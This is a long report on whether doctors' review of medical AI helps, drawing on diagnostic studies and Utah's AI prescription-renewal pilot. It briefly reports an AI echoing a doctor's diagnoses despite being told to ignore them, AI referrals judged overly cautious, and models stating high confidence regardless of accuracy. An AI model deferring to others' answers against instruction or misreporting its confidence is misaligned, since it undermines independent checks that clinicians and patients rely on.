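A reviewer may accept the AI's output when her own judgment or the evidence should have led her to reject it. This is automation bias, and it lowers *c*. She may also overrule the AI when it is right, which raises *f*.

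Automation bias alone can't explain why a doctor working with an AI does worse than the AI alone. A doctor who accepts every answer gets the same score as the AI. Her review wastes time and gives false reassurance, but adds no errors. If she sees the AI's answers and still scores lower, she must have rejected some that were right. This applies to the junior specialists who used PULSE. It applies less clearly to the 2024 trial, in which doctors wrote their own questions to GPT-4 and may never have seen the answer it gave when the researchers tested it alone.

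Doctors showed both failures after seeing the AI's answer. In the RareLens study, the AI's advice led doctors to correct about half of their wrong answers about who might have a rare disease, and to abandon 7% of their right ones. In the Everett trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis after making their own improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. These rates are good for a tool meant to help doctors, but a doctor whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes fails at it by switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice.

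The mistakes can be persuasive because a wrong diagnosis may sound more expert than the correct one. Huang and colleagues found that PULSE tended to give rarer or more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence justified. For example, it could attribute high blood calcium to cancer when the patient had just been immobile for a long time.

The RareLens researchers suggest that doctors reject good advice because of algorithm aversion and attachment to a first impression, though they measured neither. The doctors in their study had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so switching to its answer meant admitting an error and often choosing a disease they had never encountered.

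A less obvious cause is correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung, and a test result raises that to 40%. An AI given the same result also produces an estimate of 40%. If she counts that estimate as new evidence, equal in strength to the test, she will conclude that the chance is 80%, although she has learned nothing new. She may then start a treatment that can cause serious bleeding.

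*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the doctor's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The pair does best when the doctor and the AI know mostly different things, until the AI becomes very strong. If they know mostly the same things, the penalty always outweighs the added value, so the doctor should work alone until the AI is good enough to do better alone. This result is theoretical, but it fits a study of radiologists cited in the paper, in which AI predictions made diagnosis worse in some circumstances.

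The model's prediction that AI alone eventually performs best assumes that people don't get better at using AI. Its more useful lesson for medicine is that a reviewer's contribution depends on what she can see. A doctor who meets the patient may notice confusion, a tremor or an empty pill box that no record mentions. A doctor who approves renewals from a queue sees the same chart as the software, so she has much less to add. If the chart omits a new medicine, both may wrongly approve the renewal, so their agreement is little evidence that the decision is right.

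Deskilling would also lower *c*. The evidence for it in colonoscopy comes mainly from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. At several centres, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

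That is a fall of about a fifth, but it may not show a loss of skill. The study was observational and followed only 19 endoscopists, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would come to depend on it.

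Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the better-established precedent. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These weakened skills are closer to the ones a doctor needs to review an AI's answer. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether doctors who work with AI for a year become worse at catching its errors.

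### Designs that use the doctor better

Several studies suggest that doctors do better if they see the AI's answer early. In the 52 clinical studies, AI helped more when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they first judged the case on their own. In the Everett trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, but the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

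This may not justify showing the AI's answer first when the doctor's purpose is to check it. If the AI is better than the doctor, anything that makes her follow it more closely will raise her score, even if she becomes no better at catching its errors. If she copied every answer, her score would equal the AI's.

In the PULSE study, six other doctors, including three residents, saw PULSE's output while working on the cases. They agreed with it less than the specialists who saw it afterwards did, and their results varied more. The best, a resident, got 62% of the 82 cases right, four more than PULSE. Others did considerably worse than PULSE. With so few doctors, the resident's lead could easily be luck.

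It is safer to conclude that the AI should not see the doctor's answer first. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the doctor's in a sample of their cases. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked before the doctor, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answer, despite being told to ignore it. An AI that adopts the doctor's ideas can't offer an independent opinion, and its agreement may persuade her that a mistake is correct.

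Another option is to collect the doctor's and the AI's opinions independently and combine them with a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases, more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and five language models. Their formula gives a diagnosis full credit for first place on a list, half for second and one-third for third, then weights that credit by how accurate the source of the list has been.

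For example, suppose an AI with a weight of 0.6 puts lupus first and sarcoidosis second, and a doctor with a weight of 0.4 lists only sarcoidosis. Lupus scores 0.6. Sarcoidosis scores 0.3 from the AI and 0.4 from the doctor, so it wins with 0.7. The doctor changed the result despite being less accurate than the AI, but only because the AI had also listed sarcoidosis.

Groups that combined physicians and models did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding even one physician to a model improved its results, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. This happened because people and models make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in roughly a third of cases.

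The result shows that doctors who are less accurate than the AI overall can still know things it has missed. The poor results of ordinary review may therefore come partly from leaving the doctor to decide whose answer to trust. The result doesn't support review as the AMA describes it, however, because no doctor saw the AI's answer or could veto it. The models are also old, and today's would leave fewer gaps for a doctor to fill.

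A hospital can also divide the work so that doctors review only the cases where they are likely to help. *AutoAnalysis* found that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across very different experiments. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had divided the work this way, too few to tell whether it helps.

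The break-even condition explains why this could work. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and marks 1,000 cases as uncertain. It is wrong in 110 of the uncertain cases and 90 of the other 9,000. The doctor again fixes 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers.

| Who reviews what | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 200 |
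| Doctor reviews all 10,000 cases | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| Doctor reviews the 1,000 uncertain cases | 44 | about 18 | about 174 |

A doctor who does harm by reviewing all of the AI's answers does good by reviewing only a tenth of them. She might also be more careful with less to read. Having her review only a tenth is close to the delegation that Jia and colleagues propose.

It depends on the AI flagging answers that might be wrong, and language models have a poor record of doing this. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models reported 80% to 100% confidence regardless of their accuracy. Disagreement between several models might be a better warning sign than a single model's stated confidence. The 90 errors among the AI's high-confidence cases would still reach patients, so a hospital would also need to know how serious those errors were.

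### A trial that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign patients to a doctor alone, an AI alone, or an AI whose every decision a doctor must approve, and then compare their health. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' health.

Such a trial would have to be enormous to detect a difference in rare harms. In an earlier hypothetical example, four in 10,000 patients come to harm if software alone renews their prescriptions, and five if a doctor approves each renewal. Researchers would need about 700,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

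A cheaper trial would judge only the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree, because when they agree, the review doesn't change the patient's care. A doctor would review every proposal, and a panel would later use test results and the patient's progress to judge each disagreement, without knowing which answer was the doctor's. With the AI that errs in 2% of cases and the doctor from the last example, 10,000 cases would produce about 276 disagreements, and the doctor would be right in 29% of them. About 40 disagreements, from some 1,500 cases, would probably be enough to show that she was wrong more often than right when they disagreed.

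The panel would also have to rate how much harm each wrong answer could have done, and measuring that reliably would require more cases. Where both answers were medically acceptable, researchers could randomly choose which one to use and follow the patients.

Disagreements can't reveal the errors that the doctor failed to notice. Researchers could measure those by adding known errors to her queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and counting how many she catches. Repeating this over a year or two would show whether she was losing the ability to catch them, especially if a comparison group of doctors spent part of each week working without AI.

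If doctors' overrides did more harm than good in such a trial, the safety argument for having them approve every case would fail for that task, and only the acceptance argument would remain. If the overrides helped on balance, Emanuel's claim that review makes a good AI worse would be wrong for that task. Adding a group in which doctors reviewed only the uncertain cases would test whether a hospital could get most of the benefit with a fraction of the work.

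## Do results on test cases carry over to patients?

The studies of doctors' review mostly used written cases, but other studies come closer to real care. Some use actors or real patients' records, a few use the AI on live cases, and very few measure how patients fare afterwards. The AI's lead over doctors is widest on written cases and mostly shrinks as the evidence gets closer to patients. Differences between the systems and tasks may explain part of that pattern, because these studies don't follow a single system from written cases through to patient outcomes.

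### Written cases and actors

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared its scores on written cases with physicians' scores from earlier studies. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview's median score was 89%. Physicians had scored 34% with their usual reference sources and 41% with GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases that gap could be due to chance.

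More important for autonomy, o1-preview did not do significantly better than physicians or GPT-4 at listing diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. It listed a median of 92% of them in 18 teaching cases. The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

Scores on written cases can also fail to reflect what a plan would cost. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. A marking scheme that gives a point for every sensible test would give these more expensive plans higher scores.

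Tests with actors playing patients are harder because the AI has to ask questions to get the facts. Google's AMIE, whose history-taking Emanuel and his co-authors cite, did this by text chat in 159 scenarios. Its first diagnosis was right in 78% of them, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians, according to the tables published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*. The physicians were not used to consulting by text chat.

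A later version of AMIE treated patients played by actors over several visits, in 100 scenarios. Its overall plan at the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for 21 physicians. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect British guidelines, and AMIE consulted guidelines as it worked, so whoever followed them most closely had an advantage. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics, attributed many of the advantages to "precision and completeness of plans" more than to clear differences in clinical correctness (The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*).

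*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a similar way, using 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Doctorina, a commercial system whose maker employs most of the authors, put the correct diagnosis first in 82% of cases. Four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, did so in 67% to 79% of cases, and eight physicians in 57%. But in 23 of the roughly 120 cases that Doctorina diagnosed correctly, reviewers rated the tests or treatment it proposed below "good".

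### Real patients' records

For the last experiment in the *Science* study, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the full version of o1 and two senior physicians the text available at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the resulting lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

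| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission its lead had shrunk to two. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance therefore doesn't depend only on tidy vignettes. That answers a common objection, but he added that it doesn't mean deploying the model would improve patients' care.

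The physicians in this comparison also worked from text, so they lost the advantage of seeing and hearing the patient. The task was also narrower than an emergency doctor's job. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". And since the last stage was admission, the sample seems to exclude patients who were sent home, even though deciding who can safely go home is one of an emergency department's most important tasks.

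MIRA, an AI agent that Dyke Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature* in June 2026, handled a wider range of tasks in a simulated emergency department that its developers built from more than 500 real cases. It questioned a virtual patient, ordered and interpreted tests, and prepared treatment decisions, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*. On 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and trainees. The Decoder reports that blinded reviewers found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans and that it missed no patient who needed admission.

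There are several reasons to expect worse results in a real department. The test cases covered only eight diagnoses, whereas real patients can have any condition or none. A second AI played the patient, using text from discharge summaries, which doctors write after making a diagnosis. The records come from a public dataset, so the training data for the underlying models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, may have included them. The developers also acknowledge that MIRA's care departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

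MIRA's dataset, the *Science* study's emergency cases, and the patients in Google's first clinic study of AMIE all come from Beth Israel Deaconess. The three studies are therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than studies from three different hospitals would be.

### AI on live cases

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but non-emergency problems described their symptoms to AMIE by text chat a few days before seeing a doctor. A physician watched every chat and could stop it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that no chat had to be stopped. Supervisors added a remark three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added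 to as many as six chats. By the rule used earlier for prescription renewals, no stops in 100 chats is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%.

AMIE ranked the eventual diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who completed the study and in its top three for 75%. An older version scored 78% and 90% with actors playing patients. The comparison is rough, because an actor's case has a definite diagnosis and many real complaints go away before anyone diagnoses them. Weaker AI is unlikely to explain the drop, because the clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5, a much newer model than the one used with actors.

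Graders found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had seen the patients, and many had read AMIE's summary first, so the study did not compare AI alone with a doctor alone. The summary may also have affected the reference standard. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis was not based on any diagnostic test, and the doctor who made it may already have read AMIE's suggestions.

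The patients were also easier to serve than most. They spoke English, had a computer and came with a single complaint, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

A much larger study tested AI that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, followed three commercial products at 67 Moscow medical organisations from April 2022 to December 2024. These are specialised image-reading programs, unlike the language models above. On 3,409 randomly chosen scans, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 95.91% and a specificity of 87.35%. Radiologists who could see the AI's results had a sensitivity of 98.91% and a specificity of 99.83%. In patients, this means:

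| Reader | Bleeds missed per 1,000 scans with one | False alarms per 1,000 normal scans |
|---|---|---|
| First AI product | 26 | 246 |
| Second AI product | 46 | 88 |
| Third AI product | 67 | 76 |
| All AI products combined | 41 | 127 |
| Radiologists using AI | 11 | 2 |

Each product read a different set of scans, so the first three rows are not a fair comparison, but they suggest the usual trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. A hospital that acted on the AI alone would raise about 125 more false alarms per 1,000 normal scans than its radiologists would. Common causes of false alarms for this kind of software are earlier surgery, image artefacts and tumours, which a carefully selected test set might leave out. According to Khoruzhaya and colleagues, earlier studies in the same Moscow programme found that AI became significantly less accurate on brain scans and chest X-rays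 when testing moved from stored images to live ones.

The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 354 scans. The radiologists were right on 338 of them, avoiding every error the AI made, and wrong on the other 16. The AI had flagged all 12 of the bleeds they missed. Human judgment plainly adds something on this task, which supports the exception for radiology that Emanuel and his co-authors make. But the study can't show whether the AI helped the radiologists, because no group worked without it.

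These figures probably overstate the accuracy of both the radiologist and the AI. In 3,409 scans, the experts who set the reference standard found none that both had got wrong. But those experts could see both readings, and they would be least likely to notice a small bleed when neither the radiologist nor the AI had reported it.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

Of these studies, the Kenyan trial comes closest to addressing what patients want to know. It is the basis for Ranji's warning that better processes need not produce better care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial treated more than 9,000 patients at 16 clinics between April and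 July 2025. The tool used GPT-4o to read the notes as an officer typed them, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

Reviewers checked 2,000 of the records and judged the AI group's notes to be better. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher in that group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more intensive care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

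The AI group's raw failure rate was slightly higher, but after adjustment the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI. They adjusted for differences between clinics and officers because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

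So the tool may have helped a little. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about how similar patients of the same officer are, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

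Another explanation is that officers often didn't follow the advice. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a well-written plan doesn't prove that the patient received different treatment. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

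Finally, there was little room for improvement. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, most patients had infections or fevers, and the clinics already audited their staff's work. Two weeks is also too short for better control of diabetes or blood pressure to prevent a stroke. A clinician in the trial's network described a child she would have sent home if she hadn't had the tool, and a specialist later confirmed the child's diagnosis (WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). A few such cases could matter a great deal to the families but barely change a 14-day average.

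The AI relied on what the officers had asked, examined and written down, which weakens the argument supporters of autonomy could make that it would have done better if officers hadn't been free to ignore it. The panel also considered its advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of the 1,000 red alerts, and an autonomous system would have acted on that advice too.

### A machine that has diagnosed alone since 2018

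Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is the longest-running case of a machine diagnosing without a specialist reading the images. The FDA authorised the program IDx-DR for it in April 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No clinician has to read the photographs first, so IDx-DR is A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient.

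Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the software, published the pivotal trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. They compared the software's answers with those of expert graders at an independent reading centre, who had more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had retinopathy that needed a referral, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily.

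Those figures are no better than the brain-scan software's, but they came from the setting where clinics would use the product. The people taking the photographs had never done so before, and the software could prompt them to retake a picture if it was too poor. The trial was therefore closer to practice than most of the studies above. It didn't measure whether screening saved anyone's sight.

Later evidence is strongest on access. In a randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either had AI screening at their diabetes clinic or received a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. This difference is unsurprising because the AI test was in the same building, and that convenience is much of the point of not needing a specialist. Follow-up was less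 complete. Of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see an eye specialist.

The task suited autonomy for reasons that don't apply to most of medicine. A photograph of the retina contains nearly everything needed to answer one yes-or-no question, so the software doesn't depend on somebody else's notes. A positive result leads to a referral, so a false alarm usually means just an unneeded appointment. The disease tends to progress slowly enough for the next annual screening to catch many of the missed cases. For many patients, the realistic alternative is no eye exam. Detecting a bleed in the brain lacks most of these features, since a missed bleed can kill within hours and a radiologist is usually going to look at the scan anyway.

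A program that looks only for diabetic retinopathy will miss glaucoma that an eye specialist might notice during the same examination. The patient may then leave thinking that their eyes are healthy.

### What newer models may have overtaken

Most of these studies tested AI that is now old, so their scores probably understate how well current models diagnose. The *Science* study and MIRA used models from 2024, the Kenyan tool used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the multi-visit study with actors used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that its latest diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases (Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

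Specialised systems are losing their advantage as general models improve. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Google's researchers moved AMIE's elaborate setup from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its lead over the plain model almost disappeared. In the Polish study, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on tests and treatment without any medical setup. But a recent model can still produce poor plans. Reviewers rated treatment poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 26.3% for the physicians and 5.3% for Opus.

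The brain-scan results may also be out of date. The first product became more specific during the study, and image-reading software has presumably kept improving since 2024. But even if a newer product halved the false alarms, it would still raise more than 60 per 1,000 normal scans.

The Kenyan result is harder to attribute to old technology. The panel approved of most of the advice that officers disregarded, and the officers wouldn't necessarily follow a better model's advice. A better model also wouldn't make patients with minor infections recover more often than they already do.

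### A three-way trial with patients

Two of Google's large studies come close to the decisive trial outlined earlier, which would compare a doctor alone, AI alone and AI that needs a doctor's approval. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss their symptoms with one of five experimental agents, but it assigned nobody to a doctor instead. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a randomised comparison of conversational AI with standard practice, run with the US healthcare provider Included Health. That study has not yet reported results, and its two-way comparison can't show whether a doctor's approval adds anything to AI.

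The Kenyan trial shows why the choice of outcome matters. If only 2% of patients do badly, even 9,000 patients are too few to detect a difference reliably. High blood pressure would be a better place to start, because it is often poorly controlled, easy to measure and closely linked to strokes. If 60% of patients normally have their blood pressure under control after six months, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. About the same number would be enough to show that AI alone was no more than five percentage points worse than AI with a doctor's approval.

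Patients in the AI-alone group would need protection. A physician could watch for danger signs agreed in advance, as in the AMIE clinic study, and researchers would count it as a failure by the AI whenever the physician had to step in. They would also need to record the cost of every test and referral, and whether patients took the treatment. They would have to keep monitoring for rare harms after the main result.

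A trial like this might take two years, and by then its AI would be obsolete. The researchers could replace the model during the trial under rules they set in advance, and report results for each version as well as overall. This would complicate the analysis, but the results would include an AI that hospitals could still use.

The trial should also enrol patients when they ask for care, before they have an appointment. Otherwise the group assigned to a doctor would include only people who had managed to see one, and the comparison would leave out the weeks that others spend waiting.

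## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, the woman who takes lisinopril could already ask an AI to renew it. Doctronic, a health technology start-up, runs the service under an agreement with the state that would remove the doctor's approval in stages. Unlike the randomised trial described in the previous section, Utah's trial has no comparison group of patients who renew in the ordinary way. But the state has published its contract, some early results and its replies to critics.

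### How the state made it lawful

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily sets aside a rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A first agreement can last at most 12 months, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

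The contract with Doctronic is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", all the parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the state announced it the following January. Under the agreement, patients can still sue, but the Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled.

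The second waiver is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible professionals "are untouched". Every renewal carries a physician's name, but once the AI sends renewals by itself, that physician may not have read the case, and this alone would not put their licence at risk. That makes the physician less accountable than the clinician Parsons and Rodman defend.

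Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so most of the relevant evidence had to come from the pilot.

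### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure (such as lisinopril), diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners, ibuprofen and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician wrote the original, and it may not change the dose.

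The woman's request would go through these steps:

1. She creates a free account, and the service tells her that she is dealing with an AI. An outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that supplies prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers her to a doctor.
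4. The AI asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, recent illness, her other medicines and supplements, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she needs.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or refers her to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives the prescription with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

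Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they have to see a clinician, in person or remotely.

The fourth step is the weakest. Surescripts can show that she collected her tablets, but not that her potassium is high. It also would not normally show ibuprofen she bought without a prescription, so the AI has to ask about it and she has to think of it as a medicine. Her regular doctor might know about both problems, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the service does not tell the original prescriber about renewals.

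### Removing the doctor in stages

| Phase | Patients in the signed agreement | What physicians review | Level on Liu and Liu's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% | A3 |

According to the FAQ, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes on the agreement's drug list, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance. The state has changed this rule since January, when Medical Economics (2026) wrongly reported that the first 250 cases were counted for each class. The signed agreement specifies "the first 250 patients" without dividing them by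 drug.

The change fixes a serious flaw. Under the original rule, 250 patients could have been enough to move 192 drugs to phase two, little more than one patient per drug. Blood thinners might have advanced based only on a few hundred renewals of allergy tablets and statins.

Many accounts of the pilot leave out phase one. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor". But when the board complained in April, a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, as the state explained in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah had authorised an eventual move to renewals without case-by-case approval, but the pilot had not yet reached that stage.

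The state and the company helped create the confusion. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) used the word "autonomous" repeatedly and did not mention that physicians would approve the early renewals. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, mentions "phased review protocols" but says a human physician doesn't need to approve each renewal.

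The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, the office has to decide whether to grant an extension. The FAQ doesn't show that it has granted one or moved the pilot to phase two. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), published on October 9, still counted Doctronic among the state's pilots.

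Utah may also have changed its standard for what counts as review. Phase two allows checks after the patient has received the drug, and phase three relies on spot checks. Neither counts as meaningful review under the draft legislation described in the first section.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician did not agree, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician for reasons such as overdue laboratory tests or complications, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

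Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to roughly this:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
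| Refer to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

Most disputes over renewals were about whether the AI had gathered enough information, not about a plainly wrong drug. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, used a published scale to rate the risk in the disputed cases between none and "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

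These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation. The precision of the 91% figure also depends on the sample size. If there were 200 requests, for example, the figure would be based on 144 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

The 97% figure is also biased upward. The second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer method would be to also send the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

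Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a better comparison than 100% agreement, which no doctor would achieve, but it doesn't show who was right.

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved matter most. In phase one, a physician can stop them. In phase two, they would go to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them, and in phase three a reviewer would see only one or two of them. At the same rates, 100,000 requests would lead to about 2,200 renewals that two physicians would not have approved on the information available. Many of those would probably do no harm, since asking for a blood test doesn't mean the result would have been bad.

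Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how many referrals its physicians thought overly cautious. Many of those 87 patients could then get their tablets sooner. But as the potassium example in the first section showed, changing a threshold to refer fewer healthy people usually means missing more ill ones. Tuning would also mean that the evidence from the cases reviewed so far came from a more cautious system than the one in use.

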